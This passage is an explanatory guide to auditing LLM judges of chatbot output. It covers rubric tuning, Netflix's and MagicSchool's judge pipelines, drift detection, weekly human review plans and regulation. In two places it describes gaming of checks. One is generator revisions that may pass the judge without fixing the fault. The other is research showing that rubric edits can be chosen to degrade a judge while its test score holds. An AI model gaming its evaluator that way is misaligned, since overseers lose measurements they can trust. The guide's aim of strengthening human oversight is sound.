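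Adding corrected examples to the judge's prompt helps when a distinction is easier to show than to define, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. The examples make the prompt longer. If they are all missed failures, they could also push the judge towards flagging everything, so it helps to include similar replies that should pass.

If clear rules and good examples don't help, the model may not be able to do the task. A team can run the same prompt on several models and compare their errors on the same labels. The team has to repeat this comparison when a supplier retires a model.

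Fine-tuning changes the model itself and usually takes many more labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, nine models fine-tuned to make decisions got 85% to 89% of public test items right, compared with 83.5% for the model they started from. Those models learned to judge in general, so the result doesn't show what a few hundred corrections from one shop would achieve. Husain would rather spend effort on the generator than on fine-tuning judges. For a shop whose policy changes every year, editing a sentence in the rubric is easier than retraining a model.

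### One expert and a spreadsheet

Husain's guide on hamel.dev describes a simple way to collect and use corrections:

1. The company picks one expert to decide what is acceptable, such as the customer service director for a support chatbot.
2. The expert reads about 30 varied conversations, then continues until no new kinds of failure appear.
3. For each one, the expert gives a pass or fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand.
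4. The team fixes any obvious faults in the product.
5. It puts some of the conversations and critiques in the judge's prompt, compares the judge's verdicts on further conversations with the expert's, and revises the prompt until they agree well enough.

The expert's critiques are the most useful part of the corrections because they give the judge reasons it can apply to other cases. For example, the judge can apply "Fail: store credit counts as a refund, so the 30-day limit applies" to gift cards and exchanges too, but it learns almost nothing about the next case from "Fail" alone. Using one expert avoids arguments about the standard, but then nobody else is checking for the expert's mistakes.

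At Honeycomb, the judge and the expert, Phillip Carter, agreed more than 90% of the time after three rounds. Carter worked from a spreadsheet that showed him the judge's verdicts and critiques, and he said reading them made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. That was useful, but some of the agreement may have come from Carter anchoring on the judge's verdicts. Husain recommends calculating error rates only on unseen data.

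He repeats the review regularly and whenever something important changes, such as the model. After the first two rounds, he mostly looks for more cases like the errors he has found, but he always includes some random ones. He has had little success with automatic tools, so he revises prompts by hand, which is practical for one judge and a few dozen examples.

### How Netflix tunes its judges

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix automated much of this work for short messages that explain its recommendations. A message might compare a holiday romance to one the viewer has already watched. Netflix's system produced hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, too many for people to read.

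The company began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled pass or fail, with a written reason for every fail. Writing experts created some of the explanations to illustrate particular faults, a language model wrote others to be borderline, and the rest came from the real generator. About 54% were failures, far more than in normal output, so the judges had plenty of bad examples to learn from.

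Netflix has one judge for each of three essential criteria, which it keeps confidential. It tunes each judge's rubric in a loop:

1. The judge grades the training examples and gives a reason for each verdict.
2. Software collects the examples on which the judge and the human label disagree.
3. Where both say "fail", a second model compares their reasons and adds the examples whose reasons don't match.
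4. A third model reads all the collected errors and rewrites the rubric.
5. The judge grades a separate set of examples with the new rubric, and the software keeps whichever rubric has scored best so far.

The score is three times the catch rate, plus the share of good explanations that the judge passes, plus the share of bad ones that it fails for the right reason. The catch rate counts most because viewers see any bad explanation that the judge passes, while the generator can rewrite a good one that the judge wrongly fails.

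The third step corrects verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. Suppose an explanation calls a Canadian comedy French. The human rater fails it for naming the wrong country, but the judge fails it for calling the film a comedy. Tuning on labels alone would count the judge's verdict as correct. But the generator uses the judge's reason to revise the explanation, so it would remove "comedy" and leave "French".

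Kong and colleagues compared this loop with one that used only the labels, running each eight times on different splits of the data:

| Criterion | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller gain in catch rate | Larger gain, but the judge rejected more good explanations |
| 2 | No clear difference | No clear difference, as the original rubric was already nearly as good as possible |
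| 3 | Almost no gain | Higher catch rate, better reasons and slightly fewer false alarms |

The reasons therefore helped on two of the three criteria. Collecting them takes raters more time, but it seems worthwhile when the generator will act on the judge's explanations. The comparison depends on the model that matches reasons, so Netflix had people check 300 of that model's decisions, and they agreed with 98.6%. Matching reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so the figure is only weak evidence of the main judges' accuracy.

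### The judge as gate and critic

An explanation has to pass the judges before Netflix shows it. If it fails, the generator gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, Netflix drops it. Over 75% eventually passed.

In a trial with 1,000 explanations and four generators, the three strong generators made most of their improvement in the first three or four retries. The weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after 12 retries. The same judges guided the revisions and produced these pass rates, so some of the improvement may come from wording that passes the judge without fixing the fault. Only people can check for this, and Netflix's weekly human review includes revised explanations as a separate group.

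Netflix also ran a five-week test on tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them than members who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. These gains are small but useful at Netflix's size. However, no group saw explanations that the judges hadn't checked, so the test doesn't show how much the judges contributed.

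### When the alarm should go off

Each week during the test, Netflix took about 300 explanations, including some that had passed at once, some that had passed after revision and some that it had dropped. It favoured new titles, where the judges were most likely to struggle. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Netflix then compared both the judge and the individual raters with that label. The judge's score on each measure had to be at least

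mean of the raters' scores − 2 × their standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far apart the raters are. Here are two possible weeks for the catch rate:

| Raters' catch rates | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest acceptable score for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.80, 0.86, 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.076 | 0.72 |

The raters' mean falls by three points between the two weeks, but the alarm threshold falls by ten. A judge that catches 75% of the bad explanations in both weeks would therefore set off the alarm only in the first.

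Kong and colleagues chose a moving bar so that the judge wouldn't be at a disadvantage in weeks when people also found the explanations hard. This is sensible, but the bar falls just as far when one rater is careless. A standard deviation from three people is also very uncertain. If only 30 of the 300 explanations are bad, a single miss changes a rater's catch rate by more than three percentage points, so the bar could jump from week to week by chance.

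The rule is also stricter because each rater helps decide the majority verdict and the judge doesn't. Three people guessing pass or fail at random would each match the majority 75% of the time, while a judge that guessed would match it only 50% of the time. This raises the raters' mean agreement with the majority, and therefore the threshold the judge must meet.

Noisy raters can therefore make a weak judge look acceptable, though not always. A fixed minimum would prevent the worst cases. For example, an alarm could go off whenever the catch rate falls below 0.80, regardless of the raters' scores. The team could also compare the judge and each rater with the *other* raters, as the alternative annotator test does, and look into any rater whose scores are far from the rest.

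The alarm never fired during the five weeks, so Netflix hasn't tested its retuning on live traffic. The judges stayed above the alarm's threshold, but this is only modest evidence that they were good, because the threshold can drop so far.

The people reading the samples still found faults that did not show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were worded. Some compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every criterion and were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and then retune the judges. Both the raters and the judges' rubrics follow these guidelines. The team also has to recheck old labels that the new guidelines might change, so that the judges don't learn from two different standards.

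### Has the judge changed, or the product?

*Drift* is any change that makes old measurements of the judge unreliable. The supplier may update the judge's model without notice. Even if the judge stays the same, customers may start asking about things it handles badly, or the shop may change its standards.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to recognise changes in the judge itself. The team sets aside a fixed group of responses with human scores, called *anchors*, and has the judge regrade one of them at regular intervals. Nothing about the anchors changes, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed. Anchors can't reveal new kinds of customer questions, which is why the team also needs fresh samples like Netflix's:

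| Judge on the anchors | Judge against people on fresh responses | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Worse | The judge's model or prompt has changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | Traffic or standards have changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but people find more bad responses | The product has got worse |

A team that checks for drift after every new score will get false alarms unless its test accounts for the repeated checks. Li simulated a common method, rerunning a standard significance test at the 5% level after each new result, and got a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

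Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each regraded anchor the software multiplies it by

1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bet size, λ, depends only on earlier results. These bets pay off if the judge has become harsher, and a second series pays off if it has become more lenient. If nothing has changed, each series breaks even on average, and its chance of ever growing 40-fold is at most 1 in 40. If the team tracks one criterion and the alarm goes off when either series has grown 40-fold, the total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks.

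In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A stricter judge prompt was harder to recognise because it also made the product look worse, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If the alarms for the judge and the product go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge's grades aren't reliable evidence about the product. The team could therefore miss a simultaneous decline in the product until they had repaired the judge and graded the responses again.

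### How much retuning recovers

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested what happens when traffic changes and the judge's model doesn't. They gave judges 500 responses from online-shop conversations, with human scores for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and abruptly changed the mix of scores after the 214th. Software retuned each judge's prompt six times along the way. The table shows how much four of the twelve setups reduced the judge's average error, compared with a prompt that nobody had tuned, for one kind of change:

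| Tuning method and judge | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric, GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| Rewritten rubric, Gemma 4 | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| Selected examples, GPT-5.4 nano | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| Selected examples, Gemma 4 | 40% | 40% | 32% |

The rewritten rubrics worked best until the change, then briefly did worse than the untuned prompt. The selected examples were less affected by the change, but they helped GPT-5.4 nano very little at any stage. Retuning made all twelve setups better than the untuned prompt again, though most didn't return to their earlier level.

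With one of the rewritten rubrics, retuning as soon as recent errors rose gave an average error of 0.47 points on the five-point scale over the whole run, compared with 0.53 when retuning followed a schedule. But the software received a correct human score immediately after every response. A team that reviews a small sample each week would notice a rise in errors later and have fewer corrections to work with.

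### Rubrics that fit only the test

The fall after the change could be a sign of *overfitting*, where a judge learns peculiarities of the examples used to tune it and does worse on others. Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause, but *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives a clearer case. The researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their source data and used them to tune a judge prompt with a DeepSeek model. By labelling another 108 texts and keeping them out of the tuning, they found that the DeepSeek judge's agreement with people (weighted kappa) fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on new texts. A judge running on Kimi, another model, stayed at 0.71, so they used that one.

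People can overfit too. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described always reflects real learning, or sometimes just a reaction to the outputs in front of the reviewer. The reviewer who decided that replies should mention the QR code may have found a good general rule, or may have been thinking of one customer without a printer. Trying the rule on replies he hasn't seen would help show whether it applies generally.

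A rubric can also keep its score on the usual test and get worse elsewhere. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tuned rubrics on one set of comparisons and tried them on another. When they aimed only for the best score on the first set, a Qwen3-14B judge's accuracy there rose by 1 to 4 points in all four pairs of datasets. On the second set, it changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, and fell in three of the four pairs. They also showed that someone could deliberately choose edits that caused much larger falls without lowering the usual test score. The edited rubrics looked reasonable, and people comparing them blind with the originals tended to prefer them. Taking a majority vote of several judges or adding a second test set reduced the harm in most cases but didn't reliably prevent it.

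### Approving a new rubric

The first safeguard is to hold out some labelled responses from the person or program that edits the rubric, and use them only to compare finished versions. These responses should cover every important topic, and the team should replace them periodically, because repeatedly using the same labels to choose between rubrics gradually turns them into tuning data.

Held-out sets are usually small. With 50 bad responses and a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a modest decline could easily go unnoticed. A more informative test is to run the old and new rubrics on the same recent traffic and have an expert who doesn't know which rubric gave which verdict read the responses whose verdicts changed.

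Suppose the shop does this with the 10,000 responses in the running example. The new rubric passes 60 responses that the old one flagged and flags 60 that the old one passed. The expert finds six bad responses in the first group and two in the second. The new rubric thus catches four fewer bad responses, which lowers the catch rate from 90% to 88%, and adds four false alarms. The old rubric is better on both counts, even though the two agree on 98.8% of responses and the new one may read better. The person who approves a change should therefore see its effects as well as its wording.

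The team should store the exact rubric, examples and model version with every verdict. Otherwise, a rise in flags caused by a new rubric could look like a decline in the product. Netflix requires a person to approve each retuned rubric and keeps the previous one so that it can switch back. After switching back, the team also has to regrade the responses that the judge graded with the faulty rubric. If the supplier has since withdrawn the old model, the team will have to run the old rubric on a new model and evaluate that combination as a new judge.

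## How should a team organise review from week to week?

Confirming user flags, tracing failures and approving new rubrics all take time from the same few people. False alarms from the judge can easily take up that time, and the problem gets worse as the product improves. In the running example, 27% of the judge's flags are correct. If the shop fixed three quarters of its bad responses, leaving 50 in 10,000, the same judge would make about 45 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 8%.

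### How false alarms swamped MagicSchool's analysts

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for students. Its judges grade responses offline, while a separate moderation system alerts teachers when students enter worrying messages. Analysts therefore use judge flags mainly to help decide whether to change the product.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this stopped working. In six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and returned 140,000 failures, or about 5,400 a week. The company had a second LLM judge re-examine every failure, and that judge confirmed only 6%. The second judge could be wrong too, so the other 94% isn't a measured false-alarm rate. But even the confirmed failures would come to more than 300 a week.

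In one incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. Staff had to investigate to learn that the answers hadn't got worse. Regrading a fixed set of old responses, as Li proposes, would probably have shown them quickly that the judge had changed.

The company made three changes to its 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

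- **Unanimous verdicts.** Sixteen of the judges now grade a response up to three, four or five times, stopping at the first pass. Only a response that fails every time enters the main queue, and a lower-priority list keeps the split verdicts. Most responses pass the first time, so the extra cost is small.
- **A model for each criterion.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges most questions of tone, writing and teaching, GPT-5.4 judges most questions of structure and maths, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 handles one criterion.
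- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require the fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. Others tell the judge to consider the response as a whole, so that one item on a checklist can't fail it.

The sycophancy rubric shows how much the third change matters. The old version failed a response that contained three phrases of excessive praise close together. In practice, it also failed warm feedback that included useful corrections, such as "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second." The new version fails a response only if it contains at least five such phrases and the praise has visibly displaced the teaching.

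Flagging a response only when the judge fails it on every run helps less than one might expect. If the shop's judge made independent false alarms on each run, requiring three failures would cut them from 490 to about one. In MagicSchool's first trial, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40% on average for three critical judges, so most flags appeared in all three runs. This rule can also miss bad responses. If runs were independent, a judge with a 90% chance of catching a bad response on each run would catch it on all three runs 73% of the time and on all five 59% of the time.

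Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics produced most of the effect, although they didn't test the three changes separately. The judge for reading level runs only once, so repetition can't explain why its flags fell from 11% of test responses to none.

### Did precision really rise to 49%?

To measure the effect of the changes, the company had the 21 judges grade the same answers before and after them. The answers were Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to 2,482 invented prompts designed to cause trouble.

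| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

An analyst once had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure, and now reads two. However, the company checked the two sets of flags differently. In the first set, fixed rules dismissed flags whose reasons contradicted their verdicts and grouped common kinds of false alarm, and people assessed the rest. People checked all 88 flags in the second set. The paper doesn't report how many people checked each flag, or whether they were independent of those who wrote the rubrics.

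The fixed rules could have dismissed some real failures, which would make the old precision look too low. But even if they had wrongly dismissed 200, the old precision would still have been under 6%, so the large improvement in precision is believable. The rise in confirmed failures from 24 to 43 could partly reflect the more careful second check.

The paper is also inconsistent about 20 of the 88 flags, all from the judge for incomplete answers. They are described as false alarms in the main text but as real in a note beneath a table. The main text must be closer to the truth, because two other judges account for 30 confirmed failures, and adding these 20 would make 50, more than the total of 43.

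Part of the improvement comes from changing what counts as a failure. The judge for shallow answers used to flag 55% of responses and now flags 0.12%. Some of the answers it now passes are probably a little shallow, but not enough for anyone to change the product. Passing them is reasonable for a busy team, as long as nobody takes the lower flag rate as evidence that the answers have improved. The company also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, so precision on live conversations could be quite different.

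### What 100% capture means

The judges now raise far fewer flags, so MagicSchool checked whether they were missing more failures. It tested them on 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and every judge caught all of its cases. In one case, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the writing.

One weakness is the small number of cases. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, and catching 79 out of 79 with one as low as 95.4%. A bigger weakness is how the company selected the cases. It invented all of them and kept only those that both people and several LLM judges considered clear failures, which removed the kind of case that judges tend to miss. It then used the same cases to choose the final judges, rejecting any version of a critical judge that missed one.

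The test was also too easy to reveal a small loss, because most of the old judges had already caught everything in it. It still worked as a regression test. One proposed rubric passed a reply that ignored a student's message that everything was falling apart, so the company rejected the rubric.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures misses on real traffic. MagicSchool stopped including random live conversations in its tests because real failures were so rare, and it now relies on user feedback to learn about new kinds of failure. This will work for a teacher who gets a broken worksheet, but a child whose hint about self-harm goes unnoticed is much less likely to report it. Someone should therefore still read a sample of the responses and split verdicts that never reach the main queue.

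### A weekly plan for 300 reviews

Suppose the running example's 10,000 responses are one week's traffic, and the shop can review 300 of them. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours, while reviewing all 670 responses the judge flagged would take 56. Customers flag 40 responses, of which 20 are bad, as in the earlier example. The team first removes these 40 from the other groups so that no response counts twice, which leaves 651 responses the judge flagged and 9,309 it passed.

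| Part | Reviews | Bad responses in a typical week | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All user flags | 40 | 20 | Faults that customers notice, including about two that the judge passed |
| Random judge flags | 100 | 25 | The judge's precision, to within about eight points, and failures to fix |
| Random passes | 130 | Usually none | What both the judge and the customers missed |
| Repeats of earlier cases | 30 | Not counted | Whether reviewers are consistent |

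The team estimates the product's failure rate by weighting each group by its size. In a typical week, there are 20 bad responses from the user flags, 25% of 651 (about 163) from the judge flags and none from the passes. The total is 183, a failure rate of 1.8%. If one of the 130 passes is bad, it represents about 72 passes, and the estimate rises to 2.5%.

The 130 passes read each week will contain no bad response in nearly four weeks out of five, and the weekly estimate will jump whenever one appears, so it is better to report an average over at least four weeks. Even when all 130 are good, by the rule of three the miss rate among the passes could still be as high as 2.3%, or more than 200 bad responses. After 12 weeks, the team will have read 1,560 passes and found about three misses. That would put the judge's catch rate between 77% and 97%, provided that neither the judge nor the product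 has changed. The range is wide, but MagicSchool has no estimate of its judge's catch rate.

A second reader should check each supposed miss before it enters the calculation, since one mistaken fail would count as about 72 bad responses.

The repeats are responses from earlier weeks, which the review tool mixes in unmarked. Half go back to the original reviewer, to show whether their standards have shifted, and half go to somebody else. The team should choose about equal numbers of earlier passes and fails, because reviewers nearly always agree about routine good replies. If 27 of 30 verdicts match, agreement is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 98%. One week's figure can reveal a serious problem, but four weeks of repeats are more useful for comparing reviewers. As in any spot check, reviewers give their verdicts before seeing the judge's.

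The right split depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. A team whose app suggests recipes from leftovers could review only 50 passes and use the other 80 reviews for judge flags, where it will find more to fix, though it should still treat food allergies separately.

For a chatbot that discusses medicines, the team should have two reviewers read every flag about dangerous advice, and should also review far more of the answers the judge passed. Taking reviewers' time from the judge's flags to do this would leave known dangers unreviewed, so the team needs more reviewers. If it can't review 1,500 passed answers a week, it can sample more heavily from risky topics such as doses and pregnancy, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

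The team should also adjust the split as circumstances change. After a new version of the generator goes live, the shop could move 50 reviews from judge flags to passes for two weeks, because nobody yet knows what the judge misses in the new replies. If a fault produces 400 user flags instead of 40, someone should skim them all for urgent cases and read a random sample of the rest. A team that adopts unanimous verdicts should treat split verdicts as a separate group and read some every week, since they probably contain more failures than ordinary passes.

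### Deciding what to do first

The weekly plan sets how much people read, but a dangerous reply can't wait for the weekly meeting. Someone should sort new user flags and serious judge flags every day. FINOS, whose guidance covers AI in financial institutions, similarly treats users' reports of critical failures as a possible trigger for incident response. For the shop, three levels are enough:

| Level | Example | First response | Who decides |
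|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A reply gives out another customer's address, or tells someone to keep charging a swollen battery | Within an hour, day or night | A duty manager who can switch the assistant off |
| Serious | A reply says it has started a return that doesn't exist | By the next working day | The returns manager and an engineer |
| Minor | A correct reply is long or clumsy | At the monthly review | The product manager |

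MagicSchool sorts by the kind of failure instead. Its most serious category includes both mishandling a student's crisis and stating a false fact. Sorting this way makes it easy to choose stricter tests for some judges, but a wrong date for a minor battle doesn't need the same response as a missed threat of suicide. For daily review, it makes more sense to sort by how badly the response could hurt someone, how many people received it and whether the company can still undo the damage.

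The person who receives an urgent report needs the power to act on it. *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests documenting who will receive concerns about a system and whether they can modify, limit or stop it. It also recommends measuring how long the company takes to respond to errors. The deadline for a response should run from when the report arrives, because a five-day wait in a queue has already harmed the customer by the time a reviewer opens the report.

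NIST also advises companies to involve experts who didn't build the system. An engineer facing a release deadline has a reason to call a fault minor, so somebody else should confirm the severity level. If the two can't agree, the case should keep the higher level until they have found the cause.

One fault often produces many reports. If 12 customers say no return label came, the team can merge the reports into a single case, so that one engineer investigates. It should merge them by cause, because similar complaints can have different causes. Eleven requests may have failed in the shop's software, while the twelfth customer's label went to a spam folder. The case should also record the number of reports, which helps show how far the fault has spread. Merging must not change the random samples. If three of the 100 sampled judge flags share a fault, they still count as three bad responses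 when the team estimates the failure rate.

### What to record and what to tell the user

A record lets the next person understand a case without starting again. For the missing return label, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How it entered review | User flag, Tuesday 09:14 |
| Versions | The assistant, judge model and rubric in use that day |
| Judge's verdict | Pass |
| First reviewer's verdict | Fail: the log shows that the return request failed |
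| Second reviewer's verdict | Fail |
| Level, owner and deadline | Serious; returns engineer; Wednesday |
| Other reports | 10 with the same cause |
| Cause | The assistant sends its message before the order system replies |
| Action | Software fixed, 11 returns created, regression test added |
| Reply to customer | Label sent Tuesday 15:30 |
| Delete conversation | In 90 days |

For a response from a random sample, the first field should give its group and its chance of selection, because the team needs both to calculate the weights. The tool should keep both the first and second verdicts, because the second matters most when they differ. The cause often takes longest to fill in, and a case should stay open until someone has recorded the cause or noted that the team couldn't find it.

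Google PAIR's *Let users give feedback* recommends acknowledging feedback and, where possible, telling users how the system will respond. An automatic thank-you acknowledges the feedback, but the customer with the headphones also needs her return. A better message would tell her that the assistant was wrong to say it had started one, that a person has now created it and that the label is attached. The 10 other customers should get the same message, and so should anyone in the logs who had the same fault but never complained.

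If the reviewer rejects a flag, the reply should give the reason in a sentence, such as the date the return period ended, and offer a way to appeal. Giving the reason lets the user correct the reviewer, who may have misread the delivery date. The reply shouldn't say that the assistant has learned from the complaint unless somebody has changed the assistant.

### Privacy and disturbing material

Customers tell a support assistant their names and addresses, and sometimes their health problems or why they are leaving a partner. Unlike users who fill in a complaint form, customers whose conversations are randomly sampled may not expect anyone to read them, so the shop should say clearly, before the conversation starts, that staff may read it.

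The shop can limit how much personal information reviewers see by using software to replace names, addresses and payment details with labels before a case reaches the queue. Labels such as ADDRESS 1 and ADDRESS 2 show that two addresses differ. Deleting the addresses can hide a failure, because a reviewer who sees two blanks can't tell that the second address belongs to somebody else. Reviewers who need the original details can ask for them, and the tool should log who opened them and why. Automatic removal will miss some personal details, so the shop still needs access limits and deletion dates.

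Permission to review a conversation shouldn't count as permission to train on it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, requires companies to let users turn off training on what they type. If this is a menu option, users should be able to reach it in four clicks or fewer. MagicSchool avoided the problem by tuning on invented conversations, but it therefore doesn't know how its judges behave on real ones.

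Reviewers may also have to read about suicide, abuse or violence, and a good judge concentrates this material in their queue. People who build tests can be exposed to it too. Commercial models refused to write realistic failures about self-harm, abuse and domestic violence for MagicSchool, so its staff wrote them by hand with help from another model. The company kept the results in restricted storage.

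A team can warn reviewers before they open a distressing case, blur images, limit each reviewer's daily hours on such cases and let people decline them without penalty. It should also provide counselling and have someone trained in suicide response handle threats of suicide. If warnings appear only on responses the judge has flagged, they will reveal its verdict and anchor the reviewer. The team can avoid this by basing the warnings on a separate topic filter that also runs on responses the judge has passed. Some material, such as sexual images of children, may be illegal even to copy into a review queue, so the company needs legal advice on handling it before the first case arrives.

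### Do any rules require people to audit the judge?

Google Play, NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI all address feedback or human oversight, but the provisions companies usually cite don't require anyone to measure an LLM judge against human verdicts.

Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and says developers should use the reports to inform filtering and moderation. Google announced the rule on October 25, 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (August 2026), Aquino also urged developers to draw on user feedback and failed prompts to improve their safeguards.

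The required button is for offensive content, so the policy doesn't require a way to report a polite reply that gives the wrong return period. It also doesn't require a person to read the reports. A State of Oregon policy, *User feedback mechanism* (2026), is stricter about human review. Before continuing to use an AI system, its owner should be able to say that a human will see any flag and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system. For some higher-risk uses, people must also be able to escalate a problem to a human.

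In the NIST framework, Measure 3.3 calls for companies to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include this feedback in their evaluation metrics, so a report button alone isn't enough. Measure 2.13 comes closest to an audit of the judge, since it calls for companies to evaluate whether their metrics and testing processes work, including how well they identify errors. Spot-checking the judge's verdicts would be a good way to do this, but the guidance doesn't specify it. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is currently revising it.

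Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. A shop's support assistant probably wouldn't count. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and stop them. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias.

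That oversight applies to the high-risk system while it is in use. If a recruitment tool ranks job applicants, Article 14 covers the people who supervise the rankings. It doesn't specifically require anyone to check an LLM judge that the developer uses to grade the tool's written explanations.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance software company. A provider could use an LLM judge for some of this work, and would be wise to include human checks in its monitoring plan. The amended law on EUR-Lex gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which may clarify the details. The high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment,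 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

In China, Article 15 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to offer convenient ways to complain. Providers must also publish their procedures and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a recommended standard in effect since November 1, 2025, adds that the number of monitoring staff must suit the size of the service. Tech Jack Solutions notes that recommended standards become obligations in practice when regulators rely on them.

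The standard does include human spot checks, but they apply to training data. An assessor manually reads at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software separately checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The procedure doesn't include comparing the two verdicts on the same items, which would show what the software missed.
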